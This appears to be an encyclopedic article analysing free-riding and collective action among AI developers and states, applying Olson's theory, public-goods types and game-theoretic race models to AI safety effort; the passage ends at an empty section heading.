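# Free-riding and collective action problems among states and firms developing AI

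## Olson's theory of why groups underprovide what they all want

Free-riding means benefiting from something while leaving others to provide it. In the development of artificial intelligence (AI), a company or government that spends money or time on lowering the risk of a catastrophe makes everyone safer, including rivals that spent nothing. Each therefore has some reason to leave the work to others, and if enough of them do, the world gets less protection than they would all like. Safety effort here means anything that takes money or time and lowers catastrophic risk from AI, whether research, testing, delay, safeguards against misuse or security against theft.

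David Hume observed in 1740 that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the burden to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces the idea from Hume to the first book-length study of it, American economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Most later work starts from Olson's book.

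*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes safety among leading AI developers as a classic free-rider problem, because one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry and its competitors would bear most of the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the broader point that companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace back to them.

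The actors are fairly few. A frontier developer is a company or state project that can train AI models at or near the most capable level. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of developers in China. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. The two governments are also actors, since they can pay for safety effort or require it, and each may hesitate to do so if it thinks the other will not.

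In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), the obstacle is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

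### Public goods

A good is public if it is not feasible to exclude anyone from using it and one person's use does not reduce what is left for others. A lighthouse is a public good because its owner cannot hide the beam from ships that have not paid, and each ship leaves as much light for the next. Some goods have only one of these properties. Nobody can fence off the fish in the open sea, but every catch leaves fewer. A theatre can turn people away, but one more spectator takes nothing from the rest of the audience.

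Olson's theory defines public goods by exclusion alone. A good is public for a group if, once one member consumes it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the other members. The same good can be public for one group but not for another. A parade is public for people in tall buildings along the route, who watch it free, but not for those who must pay for a seat in the stands. Similarly, one country's military spending may be a public good at home and a harm abroad. A lower chance of worldwide catastrophe is about as public as a good can be, since no developer could confine it to its own customers or citizens.

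People can contribute to a public good by providing resources or by showing restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of volunteering for military service and limiting pollution. A company can contribute to AI safety in either way, by publishing a better method for testing models or by postponing the training of a stronger model.

Olson observed that firms trying to raise prices want as few competitors as possible, because any sale one firm gives up another can take. When the same firms lobby for a lower tax, they welcome every ally, because the tax cut does not shrink as more firms share it. A price agreement therefore usually needs every firm in the industry, while a lobbying campaign can succeed without some of them. AI developers considering restraint seem to be in both positions at once. The safety they would share does not shrink as more people benefit from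 it, but a developer that slows down may well lose customers to a faster one.

### From a shared interest to shared action

Before Olson, many social scientists assumed that groups pursue their common interests much as individuals pursue their own. Olson found this assumption in theories of labour unions, Marxist accounts of class and American political science. It seems to follow from the members' rational self-interest, since each would be better off if the group reached its goal and so would act to reach it.

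Olson denied that the conclusion follows. A self-interested member compares the cost of its own contribution with how much that contribution improves its own welfare. The goal's value to the whole group, however large, does not affect that comparison.

Olson's model case was a competitive industry. All the firms want a higher price, and they could get one by producing less. Suppose that cutting the industry's output by 1% raises the price by 4%. If a firm with a quarter of the market cuts its own output by 4%, the industry's output falls by 1%, and the higher price roughly makes up for the firm's lost sales. If a firm with a thousandth of the market makes the same cut, the price rises by less than 0.02%, and the firm loses the sales with almost nothing in return. Small firms therefore keep producing, the price falls, and they all end up poorer than they could have been.

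Olson argues that loyalty and conviction do not do much to prevent underprovision. States can call on patriotism and often on a shared religion or ideology, and they supply the law and order on which nearly all economic life depends. Even so, no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, and all of them collect taxes.

One objection is that a sensible member would contribute for fear that its own refusal might lead many others to refuse. Olson answered that when one dues payer leaves a large organisation, nobody else's burden rises noticeably, so nobody has a reason to follow. Another critic suggested conditional pledges, in which members promise to pay on the understanding that the good will lapse unless nearly everyone promises. But a member whose pledge does not decide the outcome still gains by withholding it, and if the rules demand unanimity,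 each member can hold out for a bribe. Olson's answer to the first objection depends on the group being large. A refusal can be quite visible in a small group, such as five or ten frontier developers, so Olson treated small groups as a separate problem.

### When one actor will pay for everyone

Suppose a safety project costs C and either goes ahead or does not. An actor's stake is its expected gain from more safety, which is the loss it would suffer in a catastrophe times the probability it assigns to that loss. If a company sees a 5% chance of losing $1 trillion, and the project would remove the danger entirely, its stake is $50 billion. Under Olson's test, an actor will pay for the whole project by itself if its stake exceeds C. Olson wrote the test in terms of shares. If the project is worth V to the whole group and the actor receives a fraction F of that value, its stake is F × V, so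 it pays when F is greater than C/V.

Suppose a project is worth $50 billion to one actor, $30 billion to a second, $10 billion to a third, and $5 billion to each of two others, for a total of $100 billion.

- At a cost of 40, actor 1 comes out 10 ahead even if it pays the entire bill. It pays, and the other four receive benefits worth 50 for nothing.
- At a cost of 60, actor 1 would lose 10 by paying alone, and any of the others would lose more. Nobody pays, although the five together would be spending 60 to get 100.

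If the actors do not cooperate, any project costing between 50 and 100 also goes unfunded. With five equal stakes of 20, this would happen to any project costing between 20 and 100, which is why Olson thought a group of unequal members was more likely to get its public good than a group of equals.

### Three kinds of group

A privileged group is one in which at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. The five actors form a privileged group when the project costs 40. Such a group needs no agreement or organisation to obtain the good, and Olson thought there was a presumption, though not a guarantee, that it would. If the project cost 25, actors 1 and 2 would each be willing to pay alone, and each might wait for the other. Olson doubted that people would make that mistake forever. This is less reassuring when the danger grows during the wait, since a catastrophe may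 leave no chance to correct the mistake.

In an intermediate group, no member would pay for the good alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who contributes. The five actors form such a group when the project costs 60. They could split the cost in proportion to their stakes, paying 30, 18, 6, 3 and 3, and all would gain. But actor 5 can refuse to pay its 3 and hope the others cover it, since they would still gain by doing so. Even actor 2 can try this, because the project is worth 70 to the other four. Only actor 1 is indispensable, because the other four value the project at just 50. Olson called the outcome indeterminate. The group may or may not get the good, and getting it requires at least tacit coordination.

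A latent group is so large that nobody notices a single contribution, so nobody contributes without some outside inducement. If the same $100 billion stake were divided equally among eight billion people, each would have a stake of $12.50, and each person's share of the cost of a $60 billion project would be $7.50. Nobody would notice if one person didn't pay.

Whether members notice one another's contributions depends on more than the size of the group. Olson defined noticeability by the information and institutions a group actually has, so publishing a list of contributors could change it. Five AI companies that could not observe one another's testing or security might behave more like a latent group than their number suggests. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, pacing is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their most advanced systems for a while.

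Olson called this outside inducement a selective incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual actor contributed. The public good itself is not a selective incentive, because contributors and free-riders both receive it. Examples include cheaper insurance for union members and state penalties for people who do not pay their taxes. To induce a member of a latent group to contribute, the incentive must be worth more than that member's share of the cost, so in the example it would have to exceed $7.50. Selective incentives can help small groups too. At a cost of 60, actor 1 would lose 10 by carrying out the project, but a grant of 11, payable only if it does so, would turn that loss into a gain of 1.

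### How much effort the actors supply

Most safety effort is a matter of degree. A developer chooses how many researchers to hire or how many weeks to spend on testing, so the question is how much effort the actors supply in total. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) uses a formula for two actors that extends easily to five. Actor i values total effort G at vᵢ ln G, where vᵢ is the actor's stake and ln is the natural logarithm. Each unit of effort costs its supplier 1.

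Here the stake sets how steeply the good's value to an actor rises with total effort, whereas in the one-off project it was the good's entire value to that actor. The value is logarithmic, so returns diminish, and going from 10 units to 20 is worth as much to an actor as going from 50 to 100. When total effort is G, one more unit is worth approximately vᵢ/G to actor i.

Suppose first that actor i is alone. It adds units as long as vᵢ/G is greater than 1, the cost of a unit, and stops when G equals vᵢ. If each were alone, the five actors would therefore supply 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5 units.

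But a unit supplied by someone else protects an actor just as well as one it supplies itself. If the others supply H units in total, actor i supplies only the vᵢ − H units needed to reach vᵢ, or nothing if H is at least vᵢ.

Total effort settles at 50. If it were lower, actor 1 would add more. If it were higher, another unit would be worth less than 1 to every actor, and anyone contributing would save money by cutting back. At 50, another unit is worth 30/50, or 0.60, to actor 2 and less to actors 3, 4 and 5, so these four have no reason to pay and actor 1 provides all 50 units.

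Together, the five value total effort G at 100 ln G, so one more unit is worth 100/G to the group. The group gains from more effort until 100/G falls to 1. This happens at G = 100, which is the best level for the five together.

| Actor | Stake | Value of one more unit at G = 50 | Value of one more unit at G = 100 | Effort supplied when choosing separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 |
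| 2 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| All five | 100 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50 |

When the actors choose separately, the total they provide thus equals the largest single stake, while the best total for the group equals the sum of all the stakes. Here they stop at 50 units, which is 50 too few, even though another unit would still bring the group twice what it costs.

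If n actors each have the same stake v, they supply a total of v when they choose separately, while the optimum is n × v. The group therefore supplies 1/n of the optimum, which is half with two actors and a tenth with ten. How much each actor contributes is undetermined, since any division that adds up to v is stable. The shortfall is smaller when stakes are unequal. The five actors reach half the optimum because actor 1 holds half the total stake, while five actors with equal stakes would reach only a fifth. Olson concluded that larger groups generally fall further short, but later economists have disputed how general this pattern is.

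Actor 1 pays for everything partly because the formula leaves out the strain that paying puts on an actor's budget. Olson acknowledged that this strain would keep the largest member from carrying the whole burden. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, found that it makes the division of military costs among allies more even, but still not proportional.

The outcome also depends on the order of moves. So far the actors have chosen at the same time, but if actor 1 could commit in advance to supplying nothing, actor 2 would supply 30. Total effort would fall from 50 to 30, but actor 1 would prefer this because saving its own effort of 50 would outweigh the loss of safety. Varian showed that the actor with the larger stake gains from such a commitment unless the other's stake is below about 37% of its own, and actor 2's is 60% of actor 1's. The commitment works only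 if others believe it, and a company or government with a great deal to lose may find it hard to convince them that it would do nothing.

### Why this is not simply a prisoner's dilemma

Discussions of AI competition often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. For example, two developers might each be able to do a piece of safety work that costs the one doing it 6 and is worth 4 to each of them. If both do the work, each gets 8 at a cost of 6, for a net gain of 2. If neither does, both get 0. If only one does, it loses 2 and the other gains 4. Each developer is better off by 2 if it refuses, whatever the other does, so both refuse.

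Some free-rider problems are prisoner's dilemmas, but many are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of policing: a person may be tempted to avoid paying for a police force that millions support, yet gladly join a neighbourhood patrol where no police exist. In the five-actor example, actor 1 pays 50 when the others supply nothing but would pay nothing if they supplied 50, so refusing to contribute is not always its best choice. The group ends up with one contributor and four free-riders, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma nobody contributes.

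Free-rider problems differ from coordination problems, in which the parties' interests agree but they have difficulty settling on the same choice. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, give the adoption of common AI platforms as an example of coordination. They list adversarial competition and the prisoner's dilemma as cases where individual and collective interests diverge, and they expect collective action to be easier when interests agree. In their view, a race to develop AI is not necessarily dangerous in itself, but it could become so if each actor's interest in speed diverges from the common interest in safety.

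The difference from the prisoner's dilemma also affects which agreements the actors could reach. Two players in the dilemma above would both gain from a deal in which each does its share. In the equivalent deal here, the five actors would raise total effort from 50 to 100 and divide it in proportion to their stakes, but only actor 1 would gain. It would still contribute 50 and would receive extra safety worth about 35 to it. Actor 2 would start contributing 30 for extra safety worth about 21, and actors 3, 4 and 5 would lose too. The group as a whole would gain about 19, but every actor except the first would rather keep free-riding. All five would accept the move to 100 only if actor 1 contributed at least 65 of the 100 units, and it would refuse to contribute more than about 85.

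## What kind of public good AI safety is

The five-actor example added everyone's effort together, so a unit of effort gave the same protection whoever supplied it. Some safety effort works like that, but much of it doesn't. If a thief can steal a dangerous model from any one of five developers, good security at four of them does not help much. If one team finds a reliable way to make AI systems do what their designers intend, a second team adds little by finding it again. "AI safety" covers several goods, and the temptation to free-ride differs among them.

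### Sum, minimum and maximum

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that economists had usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of each actor's contribution, and described two alternatives. Let xᵢ be actor i's effort and G the amount of the good that everybody enjoys.

- For a summation good, G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are an example, since only the total matters.
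- For a weakest-link good, G = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Each member is responsible for one link of a chain and so has a veto over the result.
- For a best-shot good, G = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Hirshleifer expected this case where there is one overwhelmingly important prize and anyone's effort might win it.

Actors have different reasons to hold back under each of the three formulas. With a summation good, the actor with the largest stake contributes and the rest free-ride, as in the five-actor example.

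With a weakest-link good, any effort above the lowest is wasted. Each actor therefore matches the lowest effort among the others, but stops earlier if further effort would not be worthwhile for it. Many levels of shared effort are stable, including zero, because no actor gains by changing its effort alone. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that the actor with the lowest benefit-cost ratio sets the highest stable level.

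With a best-shot good, one actor supplies everything. Varian treats this case as equivalent to summation, where the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies the good. But an actor with a lower ratio can also end up supplying it. Suppose actor 2, with a stake of 30, has already supplied 30 units. Actor 1 cannot add to these units and would have to spend 50 on its own attempt. The extra safety would be worth only about 26 to it, so it supplies nothing.

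The table applies the three formulas to the same five stakes (50, 30, 10, 5 and 5), again with logarithmic benefits.

| Type of good | Outcome when the five choose separately | Best outcome for the five together |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 50 units, all from actor 1 | 100 units in total |
| Weakest-link | Any common level from 0 to 5 units each | 20 units each |
| Best-shot | 50 units from actor 1 alone, or 30 from actor 2 alone | 100 units from one actor |

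Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision tends to be milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same ordering in experiments where people moved one after another.

The table matches Hirshleifer's result for best-shot goods but not for weakest-link goods. If all five stakes were 20, the actors could reach the best weakest-link level without outside help. With unequal stakes, they contribute at most 5 units each, a quarter of the best level, because actors 4 and 5 stop there. AI developers and governments disagree widely about how much danger they face, so Hirshleifer's more hopeful result for weakest-link goods may not apply to them.

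### One problem, several goods

The economist Scott Barrett applied the three types to relations between countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He used polio as an example of two of them. The discovery of the polio vaccines was a best-shot good, because an American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for research on both vaccines and the whole world now uses them. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, because the virus can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it.

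AI safety divides in a similar way. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, suggests an example of each type. Shared standards for assessing safety need contributions from many parties. Basic safeguards and monitoring have to exist wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. A breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, could come from one place and benefit everyone.

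### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The research group AI Impacts (2016) classed the technical problems of alignment as a "single best effort" good, like defence against asteroids, and thought that governments would probably make a substantial attempt to solve them if they were not racing one another. Published research looks close to a single best effort good, because once a method is public, any developer can read about it at almost no cost.

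The fit is worse if a method works only on its inventor's models. Other developers would then have to repeat much of the work, and the world's safety might depend on whichever of them did it worst. *Position* (2025) gives some reason for optimism that methods transfer between models. It calls for a rule that frontier developers release small "analog" versions of their large models, and argues that safety methods outsiders develop on the small model carry over to the large one. The rule would let many more people work on the problem and would require one extra training run from the developer. But transfer from a company's small model to its large one is easier than transfer to a rival's model, which may have a different design and training data.

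Even a method that works on every model protects people only if developers use it. As with the polio vaccine, discovering the method may be a best-shot good while adopting it is a weakest-link one. A developer has little reason to refuse a method that is free and doesn't hurt performance, but it may well skip one that makes its models slower or more expensive to run.

Research can also resemble a summation good because partial results accumulate. When nobody knows which approach will succeed, five different attempts are more likely to produce a success than one.

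### Restraint and security

If the danger comes from the most capable model in the world, the least restrained developer determines how much danger there is. Fudenberg and Koh assume this in their model of two firms. Risk depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold that rises steadily over time, so restraint by the follower does not reduce risk while it remains behind. They compare two strategies, racing and pacing, and find that only racing is stable when the risk is low and only pacing is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, much as a weakest-link good can settle at a high or a low level.

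Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that a catastrophe can start at any developer, so the risks add up. Restraint is then closer to a summation good, and a developer that slows down makes the world somewhat safer even if its rivals carry on. Slowing down alone still achieves much less than a common rule would, because in Gan's main scenario the rivals slow only part of the way. Gan's assumption seems better if each advanced system has its own chance of escaping control, while Fudenberg and Koh's seems better if the danger depends on how capable the best system is.

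Restraint also fits poorly into the category of weakest-link goods. In the pure case, an actor with enough at stake has no reason to do less than the others, since it would only lower its own protection. A developer that breaks a shared pause, however, may gain customers or military power. AI Impacts uses a later version of Barrett's scheme that has a separate category, "mutual restraint", for goods that need no funding but are difficult to enforce, such as the non-use of nuclear weapons. AI Impacts puts avoiding a race to superintelligence in this category.

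Securing model weights fits the weakest-link type better. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Barrett's later scheme lists securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link good for much the same reason. But poor security matters only at companies whose models are dangerous, and good security achieves little if someone else publishes the weights of an equally dangerous model. Developers also have a commercial reason to protect their weights, which they lack for most other safety work.

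### Incident reports and defences

Developers can use each other's incident reports to guard against the same failures. These reports are roughly a summation good, because each adds something to a common record and usually no single report is decisive.

When only one actor has seen a failure, reporting by others cannot make up for that actor's silence. Barrett describes how Chinese authorities kept the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) secret, which prevented other countries from defending themselves. Within weeks the disease had spread around the world. China had no legal duty to report it, because the international rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. An AI developer that hides the first sign of a new kind of dangerous behaviour could do similar harm.

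Defences against AI-assisted attacks, such as repairs to vulnerable software or stocks of vaccine, also add up to some extent, because each reduces the damage an attacker can do. But Barrett counts the prevention of bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country could reach all the others. Since no country can count on the others to stop an attack, Barrett expects each to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home. Governments may well do the same if AI makes such attacks easier.

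### What developers can keep secret, sell or share in a club

A low risk of catastrophe is a public good, but many of the inputs needed to achieve it are not. Blomquist and colleagues note that computing power, research funding and specialised staff are rivalrous and excludable. For example, a researcher at one company is not available to another. Safety knowledge is non-rivalrous, but its owner can temporarily keep others from using it through secrecy or patents. They think such knowledge tends to spread eventually, partly because AI researchers have usually published their work openly. A government may still hold back a safety tool to preserve a technological lead, even if sharing it would make everyone safer.

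A club good is excludable but non-rivalrous, such as a theatre performance. Developers could treat safety information as a club good by sharing test results or incident reports only with companies that share their own. This would give each company a reason to contribute.

But excluding a developer makes it more dangerous, and a catastrophe it caused would also harm the members. Exclusion therefore seems better suited to information with a private use, such as warnings of attempts to steal a company's models, than to methods for preventing a global disaster.

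### When safety work advances capabilities

Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety measures often need advanced capabilities and may also help to create them. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, can help people oversee the model but also build a stronger one. Blomquist and colleagues list monitoring tools, incident response plans, access controls and shutdown mechanisms as work that is fairly easy to separate from capabilities. Alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable systems are harder to separate. Evaluation frameworks are on both lists because some require more sophisticated AI reasoning than others.

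The overlap weakens free-riding in one respect. A more reliable model is easier to sell, so a developer may pay for this kind of safety work out of self-interest. But sharing the results may also help rivals or hostile states, which gives governments a reason to keep them secret. The overlap also makes contributions harder to judge, because a company can present ordinary capability research as safety work, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing".

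Safety research can speed up a race even when it is useful only for safety. Gan simulates three companies whose risk of causing a catastrophe starts at 75%. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut this risk to 63% if the companies kept to the same speed, but they race faster in response, so it falls only to 66%. Across the cases with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. These percentages come from an illustrative scenario, but the mechanism is plausible because hurrying is less dangerous when the technology is safer.

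Sharing capability findings might slow AI development. In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. But real companies publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and the model leaves out foreign rivals who could use whatever is published.

### Reservations about the framing

Blomquist and colleagues are themselves cautious about calling AI safety a global public good, because responsibility shared by the whole world may weigh less on the few companies and states that create most of the risk. They suggest building on national and regional rules first, as happened with aviation and nuclear safety, so that it is clearer who has to do what.

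Poorer countries may also suspect that safety requirements will slow their access to AI, just as they feared that emissions limits would slow their industrial growth. In the climate negotiations, this fear led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which countries share a goal but carry different burdens.

Companies may also do less safety research if they expect to have to give their findings away. This drawback of making findings public applies mainly to research that a company would otherwise have paid for itself. It matters less where a government or foundation pays in advance.

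### Why the remedy depends on the type

Best-shot goods mostly need money. A privileged group will probably get one without help, as happened with the polio vaccines. By Barrett's account, their benefit to the United States alone justified their whole cost. Otherwise, several countries can pool their funds, as European states did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an AI Safety Project along these lines, which would bring together leading researchers and give them a large supply of computing power. The project could still work if a few countries did not join, but it would need access to the most advanced models and so would depend on agreements with the companies that own them.

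A weakest-link good depends on the least careful actor, so more money for the most careful one achieves nothing. Everyone has to comply, and help should go to whoever is furthest behind. The campaign to eradicate smallpox, for example, cost about $100 million in international assistance and brought benefits of around $1.35 billion a year. Yet Barrett reports that voluntary contributions were meager and that the campaign nearly failed.

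Actors with similar stakes may need only assurance that the others will contribute. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that commitments to match the lowest contribution can overcome a lack of trust. Such commitments would not be enough for the five unequal actors, because moving from 5 units each to 20 would leave actors 3, 4 and 5 worse off by a combined total of about 17, while actor 1 would gain about 54. Those three would need to be compensated or compelled to contribute more.

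The law can also reflect this difference. For a summation good, Varian recommends fining the actor that can prevent a failure most cheaply, with the fine equal to the harm the failure does to others. For a weakest-link good, a court or regulator should set a standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls below it. With a standard, the actors also know which of the many stable levels to aim for.

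An agreement can thus address one good but not another. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI, and in Gan's model each developer still gains as much from speeding up as before.

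## Whether a shared risk of extinction is enough to make a leader act alone

Agreements on speed would matter less if one developer had enough to lose to slow down on its own. Human extinction would kill the leading company's own staff, customers and shareholders. Extinction would be worse for the leading developers than any safety measure, so they seem to form a privileged group, and everyone else could free-ride on their caution.

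*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a version of this argument. It holds that the loss from deploying an unsafe system outweighs even enormous competitive gains, so racing is irrational for everyone involved. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to states. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers or end in a loss of control. States that put their own survival first should therefore prefer to cooperate.

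A large possible loss doesn't always give a leader a large stake in preventing it. If a company worth $1 trillion thinks it has only a 0.1% chance of being wiped out, its stake is an expected loss of $1 billion, and a long delay could easily cost more. A company's financial loss also can't exceed its own value, however many people would die. Its directors may care more about their own lives than about the share price, but a government seems to have a stronger reason to act alone, because it would lose a whole country.

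### Willing to pay but unable to supply

Olson's test applies only when an actor that provides a good by its own effort actually gets it. A country that could deflect an asteroid by itself meets this condition. A leading AI developer can't prevent a catastrophe just by restraining itself, because its rivals can also cause one and its restraint won't make them hold back.

Whether the leader gains from acting alone depends on how much its own effort lowers the risk. If L is its loss in a catastrophe and Δp is the amount by which its effort reduces the probability of one, it gains only when Δp × L is greater than what it gives up by making the effort.

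Suppose the $1 trillion company sees a 10% risk and a pause would cost it $30 billion.

- If nobody else can build a dangerous system, the pause removes the whole risk. It is worth $100 billion to the company, which pauses.
- If a rival will soon build an equally dangerous system, the pause might lower the risk only from 10% to 9%. It is then worth $10 billion, and the company carries on.

With $5 trillion to lose, the company would pause in the second case too, since cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth $50 billion. A large enough loss can therefore justify a pause that reduces the risk only slightly, but not one that doesn't reduce it at all.

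How much a leader can achieve alone depends on the type of public good. It can publish alignment research, but it can't secure anyone else's models. If the danger comes from the most capable model in the world, a leader that stops development reduces the risk only until someone overtakes it.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* calls racing irrational for everyone, but it also treats racing as the outcome rivals reach when they choose separately. Its argument therefore supports a joint slowdown better than a lone one.

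### How the size of the catastrophe drops out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe has no influence on when competitors deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys it is the leader, and the other becomes the follower.

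The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of the AGI system if it works as intended.
- S is the share of V that goes to the follower, which leaves 1 − S for the leader.
- π is the probability that the system is aligned. (It has nothing to do with the number 3.14.)
- D is the loss that each player suffers if the system is not aligned.
- I is the leader's investment, which it cannot recover.

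The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower pays nothing for the system and gets a smaller share of its value, but it faces the same probability of the same loss. Tan expects the follower's share, S, to be close to zero because whoever has AGI first might dominate everyone else economically and militarily.

A player races to deploy when leading pays more than following. To find the point where that starts, set the two payoffs equal:

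(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I = SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D is on both sides, so it cancels. Collecting the terms in V gives (1 − 2S)πV = I, and the racing threshold is therefore

V = I / [(1 − 2S)π].

D has disappeared. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

A player that cared only whether deployment was worthwhile for itself would use a different threshold. Its payoff as leader is positive only if V is greater than

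[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π],

and this rises with D.

If S = 0.1, π = 0.8 and I = 8, the racing threshold is 8 / (0.8 × 0.8), or 12.5, whether D is 100 or 1,000. But the value of V above which deployment is worthwhile for the leader depends on D. If D is 100, V must exceed (8 + 20) / (0.9 × 0.8), which is about 39. If D is 1,000, V must exceed (8 + 200) / (0.9 × 0.8), or about 289.

Now suppose V is 20 and D is 100. The leader expects to lose 13.6 and the follower 18.4, so each player would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Raising D to 1,000 increases the expected losses to 193.6 and 198.4, but the advantage of leading is still 4.8.

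Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". With these numbers, it exists only when D exceeds 5, and it widens as D grows. Even a player that deployed only when it expected to gain would deploy too early for the two players combined, because it would ignore the other's loss. If both losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only when V exceeds 60 for a D of 100, or 510 for a D of 1,000.

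In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, while a follower in the AGI race has no such assurance. The loss from nuclear war therefore counts against striking but not against waiting, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find self-defeating races in a different model, where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. With fewer firms, the expected value is positive. Their result makes Tan's more credible but suggests that such a race occurs only with enough competitors.

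### Whether waiting changes the danger

The cancellation depends on the catastrophe being equally likely whether a player deploys or waits. Tan's explanation, that D cancels because both players would suffer the catastrophe, isn't quite right. Each player compares its own payoff from leading with its own payoff from following, so D would cancel even if the other player had much less to lose.

Tan compares leading and following at the same moment. A player that waits gains no time for safety research, because its rival deploys at once in its place. More time would reduce the risk, since in Tan's model the probability of alignment rises with the time τ spent on research according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed at which researchers learn. If they have reached π = 0.8, doubling the total research time would raise it to 0.96 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 4%.

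A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that if one player waits, the other deploys at once with probability q. Otherwise neither deploys and both get 0. The payoff from waiting is then q times the follower's payoff, and a player deploys only when V is greater than

[I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] / [(1 − S − qS)π].

| Probability that the rival deploys at once (q) | Threshold if D = 100 | Threshold if D = 1,000 |
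|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15.4 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 26.5 | 158.8 |
| 0% | 38.9 | 288.9 |

The top row is Tan's racing threshold, and the bottom row is the threshold for a player with no competitor to fear. In the rows between, the threshold depends on the size of the catastrophe. Even when the rival is 90% likely to deploy, making the catastrophe ten times worse nearly triples the threshold for going ahead. These figures probably understate the case for waiting, since they don't include the benefit of a safer deployment later.

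So the cancellation is exact only if a player is certain that its rival would take its place immediately. Tan partly accepts this when discussing monitoring. If a leader can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it can stop worrying about being overtaken and weigh the benefits of deployment against the danger. But once the rival gets close, a player that learns it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

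A leader's freedom to act alone therefore depends on how long its lead is. Tan's thresholds are based on payoffs at a single moment. They don't include the value of keeping the option to wait, which Tan leaves for later research.

The probability of catastrophe can also depend on who deploys. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance. If D is 100, letting the rival go first adds 10 to the player's expected loss, which is more than its investment of 8, so it would deploy even if the system earned nothing. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium" and writes it as D(π_self − π_rival). In this case, a larger catastrophe makes racing more attractive, so the people who fear AI most may have the strongest reason to build it first.

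The same term has the opposite effect for a player that trusts its rival more than itself. If the rival's system had a 90% chance of being aligned, the player's threshold would rise to about 29 when D is 100 and about 171 when D is 1,000. Few heads of AI companies seem to trust their rivals this much. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as having justified their own speed on the grounds that they care more about safety or democracy.

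Amodei (2026) rejects part of that description in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei describes Anthropic's "Race to the Top" as setting an example that competitors copy because recruits, customers and the press reward it, rather than as building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a saviour's argument applied to governments.

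### When restraint can hold

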